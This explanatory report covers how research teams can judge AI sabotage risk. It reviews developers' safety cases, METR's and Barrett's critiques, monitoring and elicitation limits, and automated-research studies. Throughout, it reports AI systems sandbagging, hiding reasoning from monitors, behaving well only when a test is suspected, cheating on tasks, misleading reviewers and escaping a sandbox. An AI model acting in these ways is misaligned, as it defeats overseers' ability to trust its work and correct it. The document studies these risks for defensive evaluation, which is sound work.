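Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the upper limit. For the assistant that succeeds in 30% of its attempts, an upper limit of 1% on how often it attempts sabotage gives a risk of at most 0.3% for one experiment, which is below the team's 2% maximum. Over 20 experiments, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 6%, which is too high. The team would need around 900 trials without a sabotage attempt to bring it down to 2%.

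A model could also choose to sabotage very rarely. If it does so once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 297 trials will miss it about 97% of the time. To rule out this rate with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 trials with no sabotage. At the same rate, a company that gives its models 100,000 research tasks a year would face about ten acts of sabotage, and a single one could matter if it affects an important experiment.

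Even the 1% limit assumes that the 297 scenarios are independent, that the model takes all of them for real work and that the reviewers notice every act of sabotage. The table shows how the limit changes when these assumptions fail, using invented figures for how badly they fail.

| Assumption about the 297 clean runs | Highest sabotage rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| Independent, believed by the model and perfectly reviewed | 1% |
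| 27 groups of 11 scenarios, with the model behaving alike throughout each group | 10–11% |
| The model suspects a test in 80% of runs and always behaves well in those | 5% |
| Reviewers notice only 20% of sabotage | 5% |
| The model suspects a test in 80% of runs, and reviewers notice 20% of sabotage | 25% |
| The model suspects a test in every run and always behaves well | No limit |

The AISI scenarios are related because they recombine a limited set of research purposes and methods. If a model has no objection to research on self-preservation, it will probably do that research honestly whichever method the scenario assigns. Eleven such scenarios would then reveal little more than one would. Running each scenario many times also adds little, since it mostly shows how consistently the model behaves in situations already tested.

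Testers can partly correct for this by counting groups of similar scenarios instead of individual ones, as in the second row of the table. They can also plant known cases of sabotage among the transcripts to estimate how much their reviewers miss. They have no comparable correction for evaluation awareness, because they would need to know what the model believed in each run.

The limit also doesn't apply to situations unlike those in the suite. The choice of situation can greatly change a team's view of a model, as the findings on Astra show. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall. But in September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often in its simulations than previous OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, though the attacks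 were hacking and not research sabotage.

Running more trials helps most with a model that sabotages at random, and less with one that waits for particular conditions. Suppose a model sabotages only when an experiment will decide how the company trains its next model and nobody plans to repeat the work. It could complete 30,000 scenarios honestly if none of them met both conditions, then sabotage the first real experiment that did. UK AISI considers it a key next step to search actively for realistic scenarios in which models fail. A team can start by building scenarios around the few experiments in its own past projects that changed a major decision.

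## Judging the cases that developers have published

Most teams that use an AI model for research did not train it, and few can run all these tests themselves. They depend on what the developer publishes, which is usually an argument that draws on many tests. The conclusion can lack support even if every test is sound, for instance because it covers situations that nobody tested. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published arguments that rely on what their models cannot do, and outside reviewers have examined them in detail.

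### An order of work

A reviewer can take such a case in six steps:

1. **Scope and claim.** Write down what the developer says the model cannot do, which version and tools the claim covers, who will use the model, and how long the claim should hold.
2. **Pathways.** List the ways the model could cause the harm before reading the developer's list, then compare the two.
3. **Evidence for each incapacity.** Ask whether the tests measure the ability in question, whether the model clearly failed them, and whether failing them predicts failure in real use.
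4. **Elicitation.** Check how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and what they did about sandbagging in the tests.
5. **Defeaters.** Go through the argument step by step and record every doubt that would break a step, including those the developer concedes.
6. **Remaining doubt.** Judge how likely the unresolved defeaters are, and whether the decision can tolerate them.

The early steps take the least work and can end the review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's case that followed a similar order. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering and AI each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression shaped the others'.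 The reviewers report that many of their eventual objections came up on first reading. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

### Google DeepMind's argument from two missing abilities

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming when the company used it internally. They held that a misaligned model would need two abilities to do this. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is working in. The argument then runs as follows:

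1. Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
2. The model lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and DeepMind only needs the model to lack either stealth or awareness. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has stealth and a 30% chance that it has awareness, despite its test results. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 6%. But a model that sandbagged on one set of tests would have the same reason to sandbag on the other, and both abilities probably grow with general capability. In the worst case, the chance that it has both is 20%, the same as the chance that it has stealth, so the awareness tests don't lower the estimate.

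DeepMind supports the second premise with two sets of tests, which it released for others to run. The stealth tests measure how well the model can act without its overseers noticing. The situational-awareness tests measure whether the model uses knowledge of its own situation to remove constraints on what it can do.

Barrett and colleagues judged both sets in much the same way. They found that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They published no probabilities for this judgment because they considered any figures highly subjective.

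Invented figures can show why the same results support one claim better than the other. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident that a model lacks the ability being tested, and a model without that ability fails the tests 95% of the time. If a model that can do DeepMind's tasks would fail them only 20% of the time, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence that the model can't do them to about 83%. But a model capable of stealth that would work in deployment might fail these tasks 60% of the time, because they differ from real work or because the model holds back. In that case, a failure raises the reviewer's confidence that the model lacks such stealth to only about 61%.

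The reviewers doubted that the results carry over to the deployed system. They considered the situational-awareness tests narrow and thought the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggests. They also could not tell whether the deployed system would have tools or accumulated context that the tested one lacked.

They also objected that DeepMind offered no proof that the model had not sandbagged. Current methods can't prove this, but a reviewer can at least ask whether the developer retested the model after fine-tuning it on good demonstrations.

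### A broad claim with unclear limits

The most basic problem was that the claim was worded too broadly. DeepMind's diagram of the argument states that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the surrounding text mostly limits this to harm through scheming. The diagram's wording also covers a misaligned model that does damage without any plan, and the tests provide little evidence about that case.

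DeepMind also did not define severe harm in the case, so Barrett and colleagues defined it for their review as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and guardrails.

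Some of these criticisms matter less if the case was a research exercise. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment, but they held it to the standard for deployment decisions. Aviation engineers would expect a hazard log and a numerical risk target, but few research papers contain either. An undefined claim is a problem both in research and in deployment decisions, because nobody can say what evidence would refute it.

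The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind calls this an inability argument but relies on human oversight, as a control argument would. DeepMind did not specify what that oversight involves in practice, so a safety team that reads the code its assistant writes once a week can't tell whether its supervision is closer or looser than DeepMind assumed.

Severe harm is also too high a threshold for judging research assistants. DeepMind's three threat models are sabotage of research, of code and of decisions. But if Gemini reversed the result of the lying experiment and the team chose a bad training method, no severe harm would have occurred yet. DeepMind's conclusion could therefore be correct even if the model could still mislead the team.

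Barrett and colleagues account for such cases by separating two classes of pathway. In a harm pathway, the model causes the severe harm directly. In a precursor pathway, which includes spoiling safety research, the model weakens the company's safety work in a way that a later model exploits.

The stealth threshold is probably too high for research as well. Nothing in the results of Redwood's auditing benchmark suggests that only one of the world's most skilled people could have misled the auditors. A model could be much less stealthy than the best humans and still get a reversed result past two colleagues who skim its code.

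### Whether accidents refute a claim about sabotage

DeepMind justifies requiring such a high level of stealth by analogy with employees. It claims that people under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, because such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. On this reasoning, a model under comparable oversight would need to be as skilled as those few to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal threat modelling to support this premise and looked for counterexamples.

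The developers offer two examples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone made a single change through a privileged channel, without stealth, and ordinary controls failed.

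The first example meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, and it refutes the premise as worded because people under ordinary oversight caused that harm. The second doesn't meet the definition, since the loss was less than half of $1 billion.

DeepMind could reply that it needs only a narrower premise, that people who *intend* severe harm cannot get it past ordinary oversight. An accident does not directly contradict that premise. Companies release so many updates that, very rarely, one that passes every check turns out by chance to be disastrous. A saboteur would have to find such a change in advance, and Redwood's experience with research code suggests that predicting the effect of a small change is the hardest part.

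However, the accident weakens the inference that sabotage requires stealth at the level of the most capable humans. A check that misses a faulty change made by mistake would also miss the same change made on purpose. Someone who already knew of such a change would need access and technical understanding, but would not have to conceal anything for long. Fear of punishment may also explain why so few employees attempt sabotage, and a model might not be deterred in the same way.

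The accidents therefore show that there is a route to severe harm that doesn't require great stealth, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could find it. A research team can look for similar routes in its own history by counting the unintentional errors that passed review and affected a decision. The count will show which kinds of mistake the team's review process doesn't stop, though it won't measure how often a saboteur would succeed.

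DeepMind was more cautious than its diagram suggests. It listed defeaters that it called important, and acknowledged that a model might circumvent oversight. It also noted disagreement over what kind and level of situational awareness a model would need. It expected the case to hold for the near future, and limited it to immediate successors of the tested models within four months. Barrett and colleagues credit this openness, but object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk from its unresolved defeaters nor explained why that risk was acceptable. They think a case that leaves defeaters unresolved without doing either can't support a deployment decision.

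### What Anthropic claimed about Opus 4

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports combine several general claims about a model with an analysis of each pathway to reach an overall judgment, rather than depending on one chain of premises. In its October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. It extended this judgment to Opus 4.1, but not to the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

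Two of Anthropic's three general claims were the inabilities mentioned at the start: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide what it had done during them. As evidence of unreliability, Anthropic pointed to mistakes such as getting two-digit arithmetic wrong and trying to collect payments through account numbers the model had made up. The third claim was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The two inabilities supported this claim because a model that often makes visible mistakes would have trouble hiding a consistent goal.

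METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the overall risk was very low, and agrees with Anthropic's verdict on each of the nine pathways. It fully accepts the claim about unreliability but only mostly accepts the other two claims.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about how much a model has to reason to hide something. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to devise any strategy for hiding its motives without writing it down, which seemed beyond the model's ability. METR replied that a model might have learned not to mention certain goals, which takes no complex reasoning. It might also recognize a test without reasoning about it in text. A model's failure to conceal a complicated plan is poor evidence about either possibility.

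This objection depended partly on how Anthropic had trained the model. If training penalizes a model for writing about misconduct in its chain of thought, the model may stop writing about it but continue the misconduct. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside reader with only the published tests could not have discovered this.

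METR also pointed out that Anthropic had rated how complex the model's acts would need to be to sabotage safety research, but had not explained how it arrived at the ratings. The difficulty of sabotage depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might conceivably manage it if a company took none. Anthropic's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to an outside team that uses the same model with less review.

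METR also thought Anthropic had paid too little attention in its report to the direction of research. Anthropic had considered how much a model could slow down an experiment or a safeguard. A model that influences what a safety team works on could do as much damage, even if it carries out every assigned experiment well.

### How the argument changed for Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer base its case on its model being generally unreliable, because it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It still cited the model's mistakes with dates and accidental file deletions, but as indirect evidence that the model could not keep a goal hidden.

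This time Anthropic made four claims, which the table shortens. METR rated the reasoning behind each claim and how much it agreed with the claim. A "significant issue" creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the report's main conclusion. METR found no issue in either report that it considered critical to that report's main conclusion.

| Model | Claim | METR on the reasoning | METR's agreement |
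|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4 | It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Significant issue | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 | It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Significant issue | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals | Significant issue | Mostly agree |
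| Opus 4.6 | The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 | It is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issue | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 | Limits on its opaque reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issue | Agree |

The alignment assessment combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing and examination of the model's internal activity. METR agreed that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. A model able to hide its goals would also show no such evidence, so the strength of this finding depends on the next claim, about which METR was uncertain.

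A clean assessment is stronger evidence against dangerous goals when a model that had them would be unlikely to pass. Suppose a reviewer gives Opus 4.6 a 5% chance of having dangerous goals before the assessment, and assumes that a model without them always passes. If a model with such goals would pass 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would pass 80% of the time, the chance falls only to about 4%.

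METR was uncertain partly because it had found misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment missed, including 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks. It had found five such runs for Opus 4.5, but the comparison is rough because its setups and detection methods differed between the two models. These findings show that the assessment could overlook undesirable behavior, though they don't suggest a hidden plan. METR also expected Opus 4.6 to recognize artificial scenarios as tests, and wanted Anthropic to study how this affected the model's behavior.

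The fourth claim refers to Anthropic's safeguards, so it is partly a control argument. Anthropic says in a footnote that its argument about safeguards does not directly address simple, widespread misconduct, such as sandbagging in research. For such misconduct, it relies mainly on the first three claims. Anthropic's case on deliberately weak research therefore depends on the one claim that METR would not endorse. METR accordingly lowered its verdict on this pathway from full agreement for Opus 4 to "mostly agree" for Opus 4.6, but it still fully agreed about targeted sabotage of research.

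### Opaque reasoning and elicitation without training

In its argument about opaque reasoning, Anthropic concedes that it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It argues only that a model can't reason about a topic through many successive steps while leaving that topic out of its chain of thought. Complicated plans would therefore appear in the chain of thought, though simple decisions might not.

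Anthropic tested this by replacing Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, which suggests that it had not hidden useful information in its choice of words. In another test, Opus 4.6 did somewhat better when given meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, to process before answering. The model evidently does some computation that doesn't appear in the text, but Anthropic argues that this computation can't involve long sequences of steps.

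Anthropic was optimistic that the paraphrase result would extend to other subjects, since mathematics should benefit from hidden reasoning as much as almost any subject. METR disagreed because a model deciding whether to cheat has a reason to keep its reasoning unreadable that a model solving an equation lacks. A test on mathematics can show that the model did not hide its reasoning there, but not that it couldn't hide it if it had a motive.

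METR also criticized the lack of strong elicitation. For Opus 4, Anthropic had tried small-scale fine-tuning on SHADE-Arena, without success. For Opus 4.6, it relied on prompts and did no fine-tuning aimed at the task, so its elicitation weakened as its models became more capable. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 sometimes evaded monitoring competently with its reasoning turned off, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 would probably succeed too. It recommended fine-tuning to find out how well models can conceal misaligned reasoning.

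### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had trouble setting an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do because the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated research tests. In one test, which measured how much the model could speed up low-level code, new tooling more than doubled its performance to a 427-fold speedup, well above the 300-fold threshold that represents 40 hours of expert work. A reviewer who had seen only the result with the standard tools would have considerably underestimated the model.

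Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants believed that the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

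Even a unanimous no from all 16 employees would be weak evidence. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with up to 17% of similar employees thinking such a replacement possible. More importantly, an upper limit on ability depends on the best use anyone can make of the model, so one well-founded yes counts for more than 15 noes. The five who first said yes may have been overenthusiastic or may have found better ways of working with the model. Anthropic could have tested which was true by giving them a week-long research task to complete with it.

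The question also bears only indirectly on sabotage. An entry-level researcher has to manage ambiguous work for weeks, which staff said Opus 4.6 could not do, but sabotage such as reversing the result of one experiment may take an afternoon.

The survey also mattered to Anthropic's separate claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true. In a summary from May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

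### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. In the summary of its sabotage review, METR (2026) explains that it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks, with no major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

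A period of public use without reported incidents is reasonable evidence that a model does not misbehave openly and often. It is much weaker evidence against research sabotage, because successful sabotage would produce no public incident and few public users give the model an opportunity to attempt it. This evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to deploy. A reviewer should therefore judge separately what the evidence supported on the day of release and what it supports after a period of use.

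METR's verdict carries more weight than an outsider's would because METR saw unredacted drafts and received answers to more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic also improved its reports in response to METR's feedback. The version that METR received on March 3 resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. For one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities sabotage would require.

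METR's access came with a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. In the end, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about Anthropic's training, and it says nothing important to its conclusions was lost. It wants such powers limited to redactions in future.

Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, worked from public documents, apart from discussing the intended claim with DeepMind before starting and letting it comment on a draft. As a result, they spent much of their time reconstructing pathways and system descriptions that DeepMind may already have had. Public documents were enough to find gaps in the logic, but reviewers needed internal access to find undisclosed facts, such as training pressure on the chain of thought.

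### Later cases and other developers

Anthropic's April 2026 update on Mythos Preview assesses secret keeping and other covert abilities separately, which makes its claims about what the model cannot do easier to test than a general claim about deception. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the text to say that it had tested one key component of its training monitor against attack, rather than the full system. A reviewer who relied on the first version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic also limited some statements about risk to the kinds of misalignment it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

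Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in its August 2026 report, which covers February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Scores at the top of a scale can't show that the model is unable to do more, so the case has to rely more on other evidence.

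Some of that other evidence has weakened too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) notes that the report describes considerable grading pressure on the chain of thought, and an instance of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources running unmonitored. The grading pressure undermines arguments that a monitor would see the model's reasoning. The unmonitored agents are a gap in the safeguards that the fourth claim about Opus 4.6 assumed.

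The report also covers an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than the top Mythos model. Such a model can do research inside the company without outside users ever trying it, so evaluators would lack the weeks of public use that reassured METR.

An inability argument is harder to make for Astra because OpenAI reported that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when told to. The table compares these cases by what the developers claim their models can't do.

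| Case | Claimed inability | Main open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | It lacks top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness | Whether failure on the tests carries over to deployment, and whether the model sandbagged |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | It is unreliable on long tasks and can't hide complex reasoning | Whether it could hide simple motives without reasoning about them |
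| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | It can't hide dangerous goals from the assessment or plan complex sabotage covertly | Whether the assessment would have exposed a model that hid its goals |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It can't reliably carry out complex covert tasks | Whether fine-tuning would bring out more stealth |
| OpenAI, Astra, September 2026 | None for sandbagging in evaluations | How often it would misbehave without instructions |

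These cases are hard to compare because each developer chose its own claim, tests and threshold. A common evaluator can make comparison easier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. It concerns rogue deployments, in which agents would operate without the company's control, so it doesn't replace a case about research sabotage. The same arrangement could support such a case if the four companies let METR give their models the same sabotage tasks, with the same reviewers and equal elicitation effort.

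## Deciding what work to accept and when to test again

After judging a developer's case, a team still has to decide which pieces of the model's work to accept. It may accept one piece but not another from the same model, because it can check some work thoroughly and has to take other work largely on trust.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Human judgment is systematically flawed on others, which they say include steering a body of research. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light that physicists widely accepted in the 19th century without supporting evidence.

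| Work | How a team can check it | What an error costs | Incapacity the team relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by machine | Software verifies every step, and a person reads what the theorem states | Little, unless the theorem doesn't describe the real system | Almost none for the proof, misleading advice for its meaning |
| Rerunnable experiment | A colleague repeats it from the described method | A bad training method adopted or a good one dropped | Tampering, and deliberately weak work if the result is negative |
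| Literature summary | Checking a citation takes minutes, but finding missing papers takes a separate search | Usually some wasted work | Misleading summaries |
| Advice on research direction | Mostly by waiting for results | Months of the team's time | Deliberately weak work and misleading advice |

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust in its author. Machine checking matters because models have also written convincing but false proofs. Someone still has to read the theorem, since a correct proof that a monitor catches everything on a list gives no assurance about what the list leaves out. Experiments require more trust than their place in the table suggests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that work that seems clear-cut involves many judgment calls, such as which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a transcript, and rerunning the code repeats those choices without checking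 them.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a literature summary misleads the team and wastes 10 person-days. The expected loss is half a day, so three days of expert checking would take more time than it saves. If the same 5% chance applies to bad advice that would send five people in the wrong direction for six months, or about 625 person-days, the expected loss is 31 days. Three days of independent expert advice would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance by half a percentage point. These estimates count only working time, and any harm from an unsafe model would justify more checking.

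### A model that passes one test and fails another

Suppose the team in the lying experiment has tested its assistant for tampering and for misleading summaries. When told to tamper, the assistant never reversed a result without being caught in 150 runs, even after fine-tuning. But its slanted reports led 40 of 100 readers to the wrong decision, compared with 15 of 100 for honest reports. That 25-point difference is well over the team's limit of 10. Nobody has tested the assistant for deliberately weak work.

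The team can keep using the assistant to write code and run experiments, but it shouldn't base decisions on the assistant's account of them.

| Output | Permitted use | Check required first |
|---|---|---|
| Code and raw results | Normal use | The same review as in the tampering test |
| Tables and figures | Normal use | A colleague recomputes them from complete records, following a plan written before the results |
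| Half-page report | Background notes | A person writes the version that decision-makers read, working from the raw results |
| Answers to questions | Finding evidence | Someone opens the run or file in question |
| Negative result | A reason to investigate | Someone else makes a serious attempt before the team drops the method |
| Literature summary | A reading list | Someone reads the decisive papers and searches separately for others |
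| Advice on direction | One suggestion among several | Team members write down their own rankings before reading it |

The failed test may also weaken the evidence from the passed one. If reviewers in the tampering test saw only code and logs, but colleagues at work also read the assistant's explanations of its changes, the assistant can influence them in a way the test did not cover. The team should either withhold those explanations during review or repeat the test with them included.

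Suppose the team attaches a full table of results to the reports, hoping to start using them again, and 18 of 100 readers choose wrongly, against 15 of 100 with honest reports. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 13 points, so the team can't conclude that the difference is below 10 points. If the true difference is three points, the team would need about 440 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10. Few safety teams could find that many qualified readers, so having a person write the report is more practical.

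### Two studies of automated research

Current models already do alignment research in which a separate program scores the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten known faults out of small open models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submitted it for scoring.

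A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that scored 80% on two benchmarks and zero on a third scored zero overall, where an ordinary average would give 53%. It also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

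For deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the automated researchers because only they could test and revise their methods. Chen and colleagues also note that picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores inflates the automated researchers' result.

A team using one of these methods relies mainly on the evaluator and on the people who chose the benchmarks. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, another compared the code with the paper, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test data. These precautions give the agents few ways to mislead anyone about a score.

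Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best. But Opus 4.8 also served as the code monitor and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed some cheating for the same reasons that the agents cheated. The scores also don't show whether the agents held back. They closed 26% of the gap on sycophancy, which could mean that sycophancy is hard to fix or that the agents did weak work.

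The case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no such score. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question, and asked authors from the original papers to grade the results. The grades were two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly, and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers raised many of the authors' objections, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

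A team could therefore use such an agent's code and data after review, but should not drop a promising method just because the agent reports that it failed. If ordinary work is this weak, supervisors are unlikely to recognize sandbagging from the quality of the work.

The study also suggests that expert opinion can be a poor basis for claiming that an AI is unable to do something. Before seeing the results, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. However, two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and some of the lead researchers were publicly skeptical of runaway AI self-improvement. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar failures.

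### What ends a clearance

The team's permission to use the assistant applies only under the conditions the team tested. Some changes to those conditions can invalidate the permission even if the assistant stays the same.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every result | All tests |
| More training | Limits on skill, and evidence about willingness | Sabotage tests and a propensity evaluation |
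| New tools | Failures caused by lacking those tools | Every test whose tasks they could help with |
| Wider access | Assumptions about which experiments and records the model can alter | The list of pathways, then the tests with the new access |
| Better elicitation method | Failures obtained with weaker methods | Capability tests on the same model |
| Less readable reasoning | Catches that depended on the chain of thought | Tests with and without the monitor reading the reasoning |

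Anthropic's February 2026 risk report sets similar conditions. Almost any newly fine-tuned model in broad use needs a new assessment, although for a close relative of Opus 4.6 this might be only an automated audit, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena. Anthropic exempts updates that use less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute if it also has good reason to think they won't matter. Compute alone would be a poor guide for an inability claim, because in the auditing game Oak's hacking score rose sharply after a single demonstration.

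Buhl and colleagues sketch a different approach, in which the developer builds expected improvements into the original case. Their example allows for a year of better prompting and software, and for further training that uses about 10% of the compute of the model's initial training. The developer must write a new case once improvements exceed these allowances. A research team could similarly require a safety margin. If it expects better tools to double the rate of unnoticed sabotage within a year, it needs to show a rate below 1% today to stay below 2% for that year. That takes about 300 test runs with no unnoticed sabotage, instead of 150.

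The February report also treats a SHADE-Arena score above 60% as a clear reason for concern about a model's ability to sabotage subtly, a condition that Anthropic did not include in its 2025 pilot. A team that accepts at most a 2% chance of an unnoticed reversal would need a much lower trigger. It would also have to specify the monitor, because Opus 4.6 scored far lower against a stronger monitor.

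Anthropic would also reconsider its assessment if a new model's training improved it over the previous model the report covers by as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. Two successive fourfold steps would not meet this condition, though together they amount to a sixteenfold increase. Other conditions might apply by then, but a team can avoid missing such gradual improvement by comparing each new model with the last one it fully tested.

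Some of the conditions that would call Anthropic's assessment into question concern human oversight. One is that a critical safety research function becomes almost fully automated and no expert routinely reviews the work closely enough to spot serious problems. Another is that the company deploys a new model where a pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. A smaller team needs its own minimum, and should check it whenever someone leaves or the workload grows.

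### Signs from 2026

OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. A team therefore can't assume that a monitor would see a plan in Astra's chain of thought just because it saw one in an earlier model's, though the finding doesn't show that Astra sabotages research. Independent replication still gives the same protection. Anthropic's conditions cover a qualitatively different way of reasoning that moves dramatically more of the reasoning out of readable text, so a gradual decline in how well it can be monitored might not meet them.

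A team can measure that decline. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of test sabotage when it reads the model's reasoning and 50% when it sees only actions. If the figures for the next model are 55% and 50%, the benefit of reading the reasoning has fallen from 30 percentage points to five, and the team should base its claim on what the monitor can catch from actions alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it undermines any claim that assumes the assistant can read only the files it was given. A research team should fix the flaw or repeat its tests with the wider access. Chen and colleagues also cite Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations when they discuss dangerous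 faults that lack benchmarks.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception, but this is only modestly reassuring because monitors have detected sandbagging poorly in tests. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false. Although the model was obeying bad instructions, this finding gives a team reason to repeat the misleading-summary test and to control who writes the assistant's instructions.

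Evidence also goes out of date quickly. According to Zvi, Anthropic's August report covers events only up to July 15, so its newest evidence was nearly three months old by early October. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, he gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. A team would have been wrong to conclude from the first two scores that this ability had stopped improving.

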